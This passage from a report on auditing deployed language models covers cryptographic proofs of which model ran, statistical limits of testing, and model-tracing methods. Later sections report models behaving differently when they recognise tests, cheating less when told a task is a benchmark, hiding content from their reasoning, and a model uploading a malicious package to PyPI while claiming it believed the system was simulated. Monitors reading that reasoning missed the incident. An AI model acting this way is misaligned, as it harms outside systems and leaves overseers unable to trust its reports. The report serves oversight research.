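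This has little track record beyond the small-scale trial with Anthropic that Brundage and colleagues report. Anthropic has also worked with the security firm Pattern Labs on "confidential inference", in which only servers proven trustworthy can read customers' data. An audit could use the same kind of protection, but their work covers the security of customers' data and model weights, not testing by outsiders.

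A developer can also run a test itself and prove the result. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to produce a zero-knowledge proof that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a published score. The developer has to see the questions, so it may have trained on them. But the proof ties the score to a cryptographic commitment to those weights. If the audit report names such a commitment and a proof links the assistant's replies to the same one, the insurer can check that it rents the model the auditor examined without relying on the developer's version name.

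### Checking a random share of requests

An auditor may not need a proof of every reply. Suppose a provider answers a million requests and uses a cheaper model for 1% of them. The auditor checks 0.1% at random, and every check of a dishonest request catches the fault. Each of the 10,000 dishonest requests has a 99.9% chance of escaping a check, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 99.995\%.$$

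This confidence comes from making a thousand checks, however many requests there are. If the insurer checked 0.1% of its 50,000 monthly conversations, it would make only 50 checks, and the chance of detection would fall to about 39%. One auditor checking on behalf of all the developer's customers could make a thousand checks much more cheaply.

IMMACULATE, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, applies this idea to closed models. The provider commits to a full-precision model in advance. While generating each reply, it records data about the choice of each token and sends the customer a commitment to that record. The auditor poses as a customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply. The provider must then prove how far its record differs from what the committed model would have computed for the same tokens. Using a different model usually produces much larger differences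 than rounding does.

Keeping the records slowed an honest provider by 0.3 to 1.0% in tests on four models. Each check took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. Guo and colleagues call this negligible because they expect auditors to check fewer than one request in 100,000. If auditors checked 0.1% of requests, as in the example above, the checks would take 40 to 90% as much running time as answering all the requests, although on ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

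The checks also miss many faults. They caught 42 to 99% of the affected requests when a smaller model had replaced the promised one, but only 1.3 to 10.3% when the provider had run the right model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. In the million-request example, about ten dishonest requests come up for checking. The auditor would detect the cheating about 98.5% of the time at a catch rate of 42%, but only 12% of the time at a rate of 1.3%.

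Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats on at least 10% of requests and an auditor who makes 3,000 checks a day. To avoid false accusations, the auditor raises an alarm only after four suspicious results in a day. If a check has a 1% chance of catching a dishonest request, the alarm goes off on about a third of days, so the provider would be very unlikely to go undetected for a month. A provider that cheated on 1% of requests could go undetected for much longer. Guo and colleagues estimate that a check wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest requests, but they extrapolated this rate from tests of only a few thousand requests, in which no honest ones were flagged.

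The evidence on overbilling is weaker. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers cannot see or count. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that inflating the token count is a form of model substitution, but they did not test whether IMMACULATE detects it. They present the system as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype ran its checks in the protected Intel processor. Without that hardware, the provider would need a zero-knowledge proof or something similar for each check.

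An auditor can also sample within a single reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, then reveals a few along random paths through the computation. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. One check may miss a small change, so the method works best for an auditor who can repeat it many times.

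### Proofs of training data

Proving what a model was trained on is harder, because training involves far more computation and data than producing a reply. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof-of-training-data. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers it will use, then gives the auditor the training code, the data in order and copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor reruns some stretches of training to check whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. The auditor can also test whether each copy fits the most recent data unusually well, since models briefly overfit to the data they were just trained on. The method ties the final weights to an ordered dataset and a training procedure. But the auditor has to see the data, and the evidence for the stretches that nobody reruns is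 only statistical, so a few extra documents might go unnoticed.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) presents a system that keeps the data secret. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset, and the proof binds a model's answer to the model and the model to that dataset. Producing a proof takes less than a second, partly because the system does not prove the training steps. Namazi and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if that is right, the model could also have learned from other data, which a regulator will often care about more.

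*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove the training steps, but only for fine-tuning methods that adjust a small part of a model. The proof ties the finished model to a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed list of data with its sources and licences. It covers which examples the program selected and how each batch changed the weights. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take five to nine hours. The paper digresses at length on subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, which is a reason to want its figures independently reproduced.

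The proof doesn't cover anything that went into the starting model. Suppose the developer promised not to train on the insurer's conversations. It could prove that the latest fine-tuning used none of them even if the original training included them.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports newer proofs of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Proving a challenge of 512 tokens took between 16 and 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so each challenge covers only a tiny part of a training run. Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that methods for verifying training fall far short of what the most advanced models would need.

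### Lawful data and good behaviour

A proof that a model was trained on a given dataset does not show that the data was obtained lawfully, because a developer can also commit to a collection of pirated novels. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the list of data includes licences, and the proof can enforce a limit on how much the program uses from each source. The proof will still be valid if someone has entered a false licence. To check a licence, an auditor has to compare the entry with the contract or ask the copyright holder.

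Proving which model ran also doesn't show that the model behaves well. If the claims assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage, the developer may be able to prove that the promised model wrote the reply. The customer would still have the wrong answer, but the insurer could rule out a secret substitution and assign responsibility by looking at its own prompt, the retrieved documents and the model's known weaknesses.

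Regulators could use proofs to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models, a use listed in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). But a company could attach proofs to its public replies while running an unapproved model on other machines. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know which computers the company has and what each is doing.

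## Whether testing can predict behaviour in use

A cryptographic proof can show that a reply came from a model an auditor has tested, but the insurer still depends on how well those tests predicted the replies customers would get.

### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the assistant fails in a fraction $p$ of conversations and an auditor runs $n$ independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. If the auditor sees none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that solves

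$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, which allows 500 failures in a month of 50,000 conversations. The true rate may be zero, but an auditor can't distinguish zero from one in a thousand with 300 tests. To lower the bound to one failure a month, the auditor needs about 150,000 clean tests, equal to three months of customer conversations. Running them at 1.3 pence each would cost about 2,000 pounds, but a person who spent a minute marking each one would need 2,500 hours. If one test failed, the bound would rise to about $4.7/n$, and the auditor would need nearly 240,000 tests to reach the same limit.

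The formula also rests on assumptions that are easy to violate. The test questions have to resemble what customers ask, and the model and the software around it have to stay the same after testing. The tests must also be independent. If an auditor writes ten versions of each of 30 questions, and the assistant handles all ten alike, the 300 tests count as only 30 and the bound is about 10%. Finally, the marker has to recognise every failure, because missing half of them doubles the bound.

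Engineers met this limit long before language models existed. Regulators expect the most critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the formula above, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Two papers from 1993 explained why this much testing is hard to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing can give it only about even odds of running another thousand without failing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered running several separately written versions of a program and letting them outvote a faulty one. This multiplies the reliability only if the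 versions fail independently, and showing that they do takes as much testing as before.

The insurer could make the same mistake with a second model that checks the assistant's replies. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations and the checker misses one dangerous reply in 100, the insurer might conclude that dangerous advice will reach a customer in only one conversation in 100,000. But both models may misread the same clause for the same reason, so the checker may miss more of the assistant's errors than this estimate assumes.

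The $3/n$ bound applies to the old rule-based program as much as to the assistant, but an auditor of the old program could also read the code. After finding the line that compares a claim with the 1,000-pound limit, the auditor could try 999, 1,000 and 1,001 pounds and be fairly sure about every other amount. Nobody can reason that way from a language model's weights, so an audit of the assistant has to rely much more on testing.

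### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling, the weighted random choice of each token, is the most obvious source of variation. Suppose the assistant answers a question about frozen pipes wrongly 2% of the time. An auditor who asks it once will probably see a correct answer and mark the question as passed. The auditor would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. An audit limited to 2,000 conversations can therefore cover 2,000 questions once each or 13 questions about 150 times each.

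Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, found that the main cause is variation in the number of requests a server processes together. Many engineers instead blame the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish. The number of requests in each batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 0.1. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and after that the replies diverge.

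To measure the effect, the researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Both are correct, and the experiment did not measure how often such differences turn a right answer into a wrong one.

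The researchers then rewrote the arithmetic so that it follows the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The change slowed the server down. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. In the same month, LMSYS added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

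This partly restores repeatability. If a customer complains, an auditor could replay the conversation and get the same reply, as long as the model, the serving software and the type of chip were the same. The insurer can't arrange this alone, because the developer runs the servers. It also doesn't make the assistant more accurate. If the most likely answer to a question is wrong, every customer who asks it in the same words will get that wrong answer.

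### Wording, long conversations and tools

Customers rarely word their requests the way an auditor does. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each and varied the wording. Asking politely raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, but these effects largely cancelled out on average. An auditor who tests only one wording can therefore get the overall error rate about right and still misjudge which questions a model tends to get wrong.

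Models also change their answers based on what people say about themselves. On political questionnaires, for instance, leading models lean left by default, but their answers shift sharply when the person asking claims to be a conservative Republican.

Long conversations add another kind of variation, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or piece by piece. Performance fell by 39% on average when the details arrived piece by piece, mainly because the results became less consistent. Newer models may do better, but the claims assistant also collects the details of a loss piece by piece, so a test made up of single, complete questions would be too easy.

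Tools further widen the range of situations a model can face. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of going wrong and the task takes 20 steps, about 18% of attempts will contain an error. Conditions outside the model also change between attempts. For example, a policy lookup may time out, or a document may contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six AI agents email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted command-line access, and put them on a live chat server for 14 days. Twenty researchers made friendly and hostile requests of the agents. The team recorded ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. The study is good evidence that free interaction reveals faults, but it is not evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter them, because some of the researchers were trying to cause them.

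### Who seems to be asking

In *user awareness in frontier models*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on who appears to be using it, even when the task is unrelated to the user. They worked mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which includes the account holder's email address in the text the model receives.

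One study used made-up accounts for 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each identity presented the model with the same four tasks, each with 100 items. The model had to predict its own choice in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade a chatbot's reply, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful.

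The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, the model's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary people. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of ten. It refused outright about as often with both groups.

Some people changed the model's behaviour much more. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's stated confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, a linguist known for her criticism of language models, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Chance alone would typically put the most extreme of 280 people about three standard deviations from the mean, but Askell's confidence figure was nearly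 eight away.

The team then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for Askell in 22 models, significantly so in 16. But when the team tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, another developer's model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest overall shift and Askell ranked 45th. An auditor could hardly have predicted either name. The models' written reasoning would not have helped much, because in the main experiment it mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials.

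Most of these outcomes are a model's statements about itself or its grades for someone else's work, so the study is weaker evidence of how well the model serves people. A shift of one or two points would not matter to a household insurer, and few of its customers are famous AI researchers. However, auditors often test with invented names and companies, or from a work address that names the auditing firm, and Zhong and colleagues warn that such tests may miss behaviour that depends on real identities. The insurer's auditor could at least use test accounts that look like those of ordinary policyholders.

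### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because the conversation looks like a test, a possibility that models now often raise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI has named this as an important limitation of its own results. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' recognition of tests had risen within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

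A test can still predict a model's behaviour in use even if the model recognises the test. This is true if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, or if it is just as suspicious of real customers. The auditor needs to know how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and use, and there is much less evidence about that than about whether models recognise tests.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's scoring, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a substantive choice, in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Without those estimates, a reader can't adjust the other results to account for it.

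The blogger peralice (2026) made one rough measurement in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by giving Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. As peralice makes clear, the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, but the roughly fivefold difference is large enough to take seriously.

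The $3/n$ bound shows how much this could weaken an auditor's evidence. Suppose the claims assistant passes 150,000 tests, recognises 96% of them as tests, and behaves differently when it doesn't. If it never mistakes real customers' questions for tests, only the other 6,000 tests are evidence of how it treats customers. The bound then rises from one failure a month to 25. This is a pessimistic case, since questions about burst pipes look much less like a safety test than the scenarios AISI uses.

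### Auditing as a hypothesis test

Testing is still useful despite these limits, and researchers have proposed several ways to get more out of it. One is to state in advance how often an audit will reach the wrong verdict. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and judge it by how often it reports a breach when the system complies and how often it detects a real breach. An auditor sets a maximum false alarm rate, then looks for the test that detects the most real breaches without exceeding that rate.

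In the earlier audit of 2,000 questions, the auditor presumes compliance with a limit of 1% wrong answers and reports a breach at 29 or more wrong answers. The audit would have about a 97% chance of catching an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time, but only about a 60% chance of catching one that is wrong 1.5% of the time. A client who reads both figures can judge how strongly a pass supports compliance, but most audit reports don't give enough information to do this.

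Repeating audits weakens the guarantee. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an insurer that complies all year and is audited monthly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor can compensate by requiring stronger evidence of a breach in each audit, but will then miss more real breaches. Cen and Alur add that compensating is harder when the number of audits isn't known in advance, or when the result of one audit determines whether there is another. Reusing the same questions also invalidates the basic guarantees.

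The approach assumes that the auditor knows roughly what customers will ask. Cen and Alur point out that without a model of those questions, the two error rates are undefined. Suppose the assistant gets half of all flood questions wrong and 0.5% of everything else. If 1% of questions concern floods, its overall error rate is just under 1%, and it complies. After a storm, when 10% of questions concern floods, the same assistant gets about 5.5% wrong. The auditor made no statistical error, but the verdict applied to the earlier mix of questions. Reporting error rates separately for each subject would let the insurer recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

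### Forecasting rare failures

A hypothesis test about a rate still needs very many questions when the rate is tiny. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each question. Asking a question once gives only a pass or a fail, but asking it many times, or reading the model's token probabilities, gives the chance that it produces a particular failure, which they call its elicitation probability. This chance may be measurable even when it is so small that asking the question once would almost certainly reveal no failure.

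They then study how the riskiest questions get worse as the number of questions grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. In many of their experiments, it roughly followed the rule

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that the auditor estimates from the ten riskiest test questions. The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

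Suppose the insurer's auditor measures, for each of 1,000 questions, the chance that the assistant tells a customer to switch the power back on in a flooded kitchen. One question in 100 has a chance above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a chance above 1%. Between those two points, $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in questions, the auditor gets the forecasts below.

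| Number of questions, $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Chance of failure for the riskiest one in $n$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 50,000 | 2.3 | 10% | Forecast |

So a month of real use would probably include a question that draws the dangerous advice roughly 10% of the time, although the worst test question drew it only 1% of the time. Small risks can also add up. If each of 50,000 questions had a one in 50,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the month would be 63%.

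Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 misuse queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest few.

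A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough for an insurer deciding what to fix first. It is too imprecise to certify that a limit has been met, since a forecast of five failures a month could mean one every two months or fifty a month. Collecting a thousand replies to each of 1,000 questions would also cost the insurer about 13,000 pounds before anyone marked them, although Jones and colleagues suggest dropping low-risk questions early to save money.

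The method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to show the trend among the riskiest questions. If no test question mentions a gas leak, the forecast will not cover gas leaks. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may change their questions in response to the model, but they did not study this effect. They checked their forecasts against larger sets of machine-written queries, at most a thousand times the size of the test, and not against the behaviour of a released product.

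### Searching for failures

An auditor can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for it to appear in a random sample. Bloom, an open-source tool, does this with a second language model. Given a description of an unwanted behaviour, this model generates situations in which the behaviour might arise, plays the user, and scores each conversation from 0 to 10. But Bloom doesn't adapt from one conversation to the next. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds two kinds of adaptation. The auditing model revises its approach based on earlier scores, and the software biases the tested model's choice of tokens towards the behaviour.

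The tilt combines the model's normal probabilities for the next token, $p$, with its probabilities when it is instructed to show the behaviour, $q$. The software picks each token in proportion to $p\,q^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. One of the behaviours was a harmless quirk that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, which brought up goblins in unrelated conversations. Suppose the next word is either "rain", with a normal probability of 98%, or "goblins", with 2%, and the instructions change these to 30% and 70%. With $\beta = 2$, the tilt raises the chance of "goblins" from 2% to 10%. A word that the model would almost never produce stays excluded, so the output remains close to what the model might really write.

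Skapars and Manino tested four small open-weight models on eight behaviours, using 100 situations for each combination of model and behaviour. Their method beat Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations with the same computing time. It raised the average score for encouraging self-harm in one model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 51% to 100% of the maximum. Under Bloom, that model had appeared more than 30 points safer than a rival on three behaviours, but under their method the two appeared equally unsafe.

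Skapars and Manino note that these scores show how readily a search can bring out a behaviour, and are not failure rates. In a separate comparison, they found that it took between 11 and 898 ordinary replies to match the score of one tilted reply. For Qwen3.5-4B, political bias and encouraging self-harm started from similar gaps in score, yet one took 63 ordinary replies and the other 898. An insurer that read the scores as frequencies would misjudge which problem its customers were likely to meet.

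The search is most useful for disproving a claim that something never happens, and for giving developers examples of behaviour to study and train away. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations the auditing model generates. The method also assumes that the model scoring the conversations is reliable, and it needs the tested model's token probabilities, a form of grey-box access the insurer may not have. Skapars and Manino tested only small models and note that more capable ones may recognise artificial situations as tests.

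Searching for rare failures could help forecast them if a method produced those failures in the proportions in which they would really occur. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares attempts to build such a method, scoring each on how realistic and varied its examples are, how often they show the behaviour, and how much computing it takes. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which is to run the model until it fails naturally, collect the failures, and train a copy of the model on them. For a failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations, collecting enough examples takes a lot of computing, so the baseline leaves much of the original problem unsolved.

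### Scoring forecasts against real use

Researchers could find out how well testing predicts behaviour by scoring predictions as they would weather forecasts. Before a release, the developer or auditor would list possible failures and predict a rate for each, with a range. They could publish a cryptographic commitment to the list so that nobody could revise it later. After the release, someone else would count the failures and score the predictions.

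Counting rare failures is difficult but possible. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like the four in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, the transcripts came from testing, training and internal logs, not from customers. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out some runs with internet access. Searches can miss cases, so the people scoring the conversations should also read a random sample of those the software passed as harmless.

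The insurer has too few conversations to measure the rates of the rarest failures alone. Measuring a rate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 observed failures. If dangerous advice occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the insurer would need a million conversations, or 20 months of business, and the model would probably change several times during that period. A developer with thousands of business customers could collect as many conversations in days, if its contracts and privacy law allowed it to examine them. For more common faults, such as misquoting an excess, the insurer's own logs would be enough.

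The predictions should be compared with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that the new version will fail as often as the old one. They should also cover many kinds of failure. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges for 50 kinds, about 45 of the true rates should fall inside them. More misses than that, in both directions, would suggest that the ranges were too narrow. If the true rates were repeatedly higher than predicted, the more likely explanations would be that the test questions were too easy or that the models behaved better under test than in use.

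To tell those two explanations apart, the auditor could take a sample of real conversations, remove personal details, and send the customers' messages to the same version of the model again. If the model failed about as often as it had with customers, the written test questions were probably at fault. If it failed less often, something about the test itself was changing its behaviour.

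## Whether logs and traces explain what a model did

Replaying real conversations can show that a model fails more often with customers than in tests, but not why a particular customer got a wrong answer. Someone investigating a wrong answer may want to know what happened, which component was at fault, or why the model produced that answer. A trace is much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

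Suppose the insurer lets the claims assistant settle small claims, and the assistant wrongly refuses one. The customer's pipe burst while she was on holiday. Her policy covers water damage unless the home was empty for more than 30 days in a row, and she was away for 18. The insurer had turned on content recording, so the trace includes the text of each step.

| Step | What the trace holds | Correct? |
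|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | House empty from 28 May to 15 June | Yes |
| Retrieved document | Current clause, with the 30-day limit | Yes |
| Policy lookup | Policy in force, excess 250 pounds | Yes |
| Reply | Claim refused because the home was empty for more than 30 days | No |

An auditor can tell from this what happened and make a good guess at which component was at fault. The search returned the right clause and the lookup returned the right record, so the error arose when the model turned them into a reply. If the search had also returned a withdrawn clause with a 14-day limit, an engineer could reasonably blame either the search or the model.

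The trace doesn't show why the model wrote "more than 30 days". The model may have miscounted because the holiday ran across the end of a month, or the word "empty" may have made a refusal more likely regardless of the dates. The insurer would like to know which, because each cause puts different customers at risk.

### The model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. For the refused claim, it might contain the line "28 May to 15 June is 48 days", which would seem to explain the refusal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) calls the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal at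 present, but one under significant pressure.

One difficulty is that models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes or less. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not estimate how often models do this in ordinary use.

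OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what gives models the ability to work without written reasoning and the ability to control what they write in it. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

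The insurer's problem predates these trends. A person can compare 18 days with 30 in a few seconds, so even the earlier models could probably have decided this claim without writing out any steps. The written reasoning may record how the model reached its answer, or it may just be plausible text that precedes the answer. The insurer may not be able to read the reasoning at all, because some providers hide it from customers.

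### A stated belief that did not explain the action

Anthropic's investigation of its hacking incidents shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead even an investigator who has all of it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a security exercise against a fictional company. The model's prompt described an environment without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated, but it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed the package.

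Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) largely accepted the model's account. It described the model as believing that the repository was part of the exercise, and the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

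The company later showed each result from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

Asking the model afterwards did not settle the matter. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56% of cases to saying it was completely certain there was none.

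AISI had a similar incident with the same model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of that incident in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

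An auditor should also treat the claims assistant's stated reasons as leads to check. If the insurer asks the assistant why it refused the claim, it will generate new text about the refusal, and a differently worded question may get a different explanation.

### Replaying with one input changed

A more direct way to find a cause is to rerun the conversation with one thing changed. If the reply differs and everything else stayed the same, that change caused the difference. The insurer can do this with a rented model as long as the developer still offers that version.

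Because the same input can get different answers, the insurer should replay each version many times. It might get results such as these:

| Version of the message | Refusals in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| The word "empty" removed, same dates | 17 |
| Dates changed to 1 to 19 June, also 18 days | 3 |

The end of the month now looks like the cause. The difference between 18 and 3 refusals is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten replays of each version, the same difference in rates would be about 1.1 standard errors, and an engineer could not rule out chance. At 1.3 pence a conversation, all 300 replays cost about four pounds.

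If the model always gave the same reply to the same message, a trivial edit, such as a moved comma, could still flip the reply. The engineer would therefore have to try several pairs of dates to show that the month mattered. Even a convincing replay shows which input made the difference but doesn't show how the model used it.

Anthropic used replays to test whether Mythos 5's stated belief had driven its actions. Researchers added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The stated belief is therefore a poor explanation of the behaviour. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original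 route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Replays also cast doubt on a favorable interpretation of another of the incidents, in which an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. In its July account, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers replayed parts of that run, the model usually continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck. Nobody could have learned that from the original trace, which records only one of the ways the run might have gone.

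In these experiments, the researchers could not reproduce the original environment exactly. They also replayed only parts of each run, so some of the misbehaviour may have carried over from earlier steps. Another language model graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. A grader that is too lenient in one condition will usually be too lenient in the other.

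### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal state directly. Anthropic used two tools for this on the incidents. A natural language autoencoder turns activations, the model's intermediate numbers, into a paragraph describing them. A template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The autoencoder's descriptions can include false details, and the lens only scores single words, so Anthropic looked for concepts that appeared in the results of both tools.

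The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state supported. They also weakly suggested that the internal research model had rationalised the evidence in order to continue. Anthropic still places the most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience of interpreting them. That is a fair reason to be careful with the newer tools, but in July the company had drawn the wrong conclusion from the more familiar evidence.

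Taylor reports that in some products, developers have begun to use simple tools of this kind, such as small programs trained to detect one property in the activations. More advanced tools are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety is critical.

### Model judges and explicit rules

The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions. Few auditors could read many records of that length, so companies often use a second language model to review them. That model can also suggest why something went wrong, but it may rely on the same misleading text. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat it as if nothing real was at stake.

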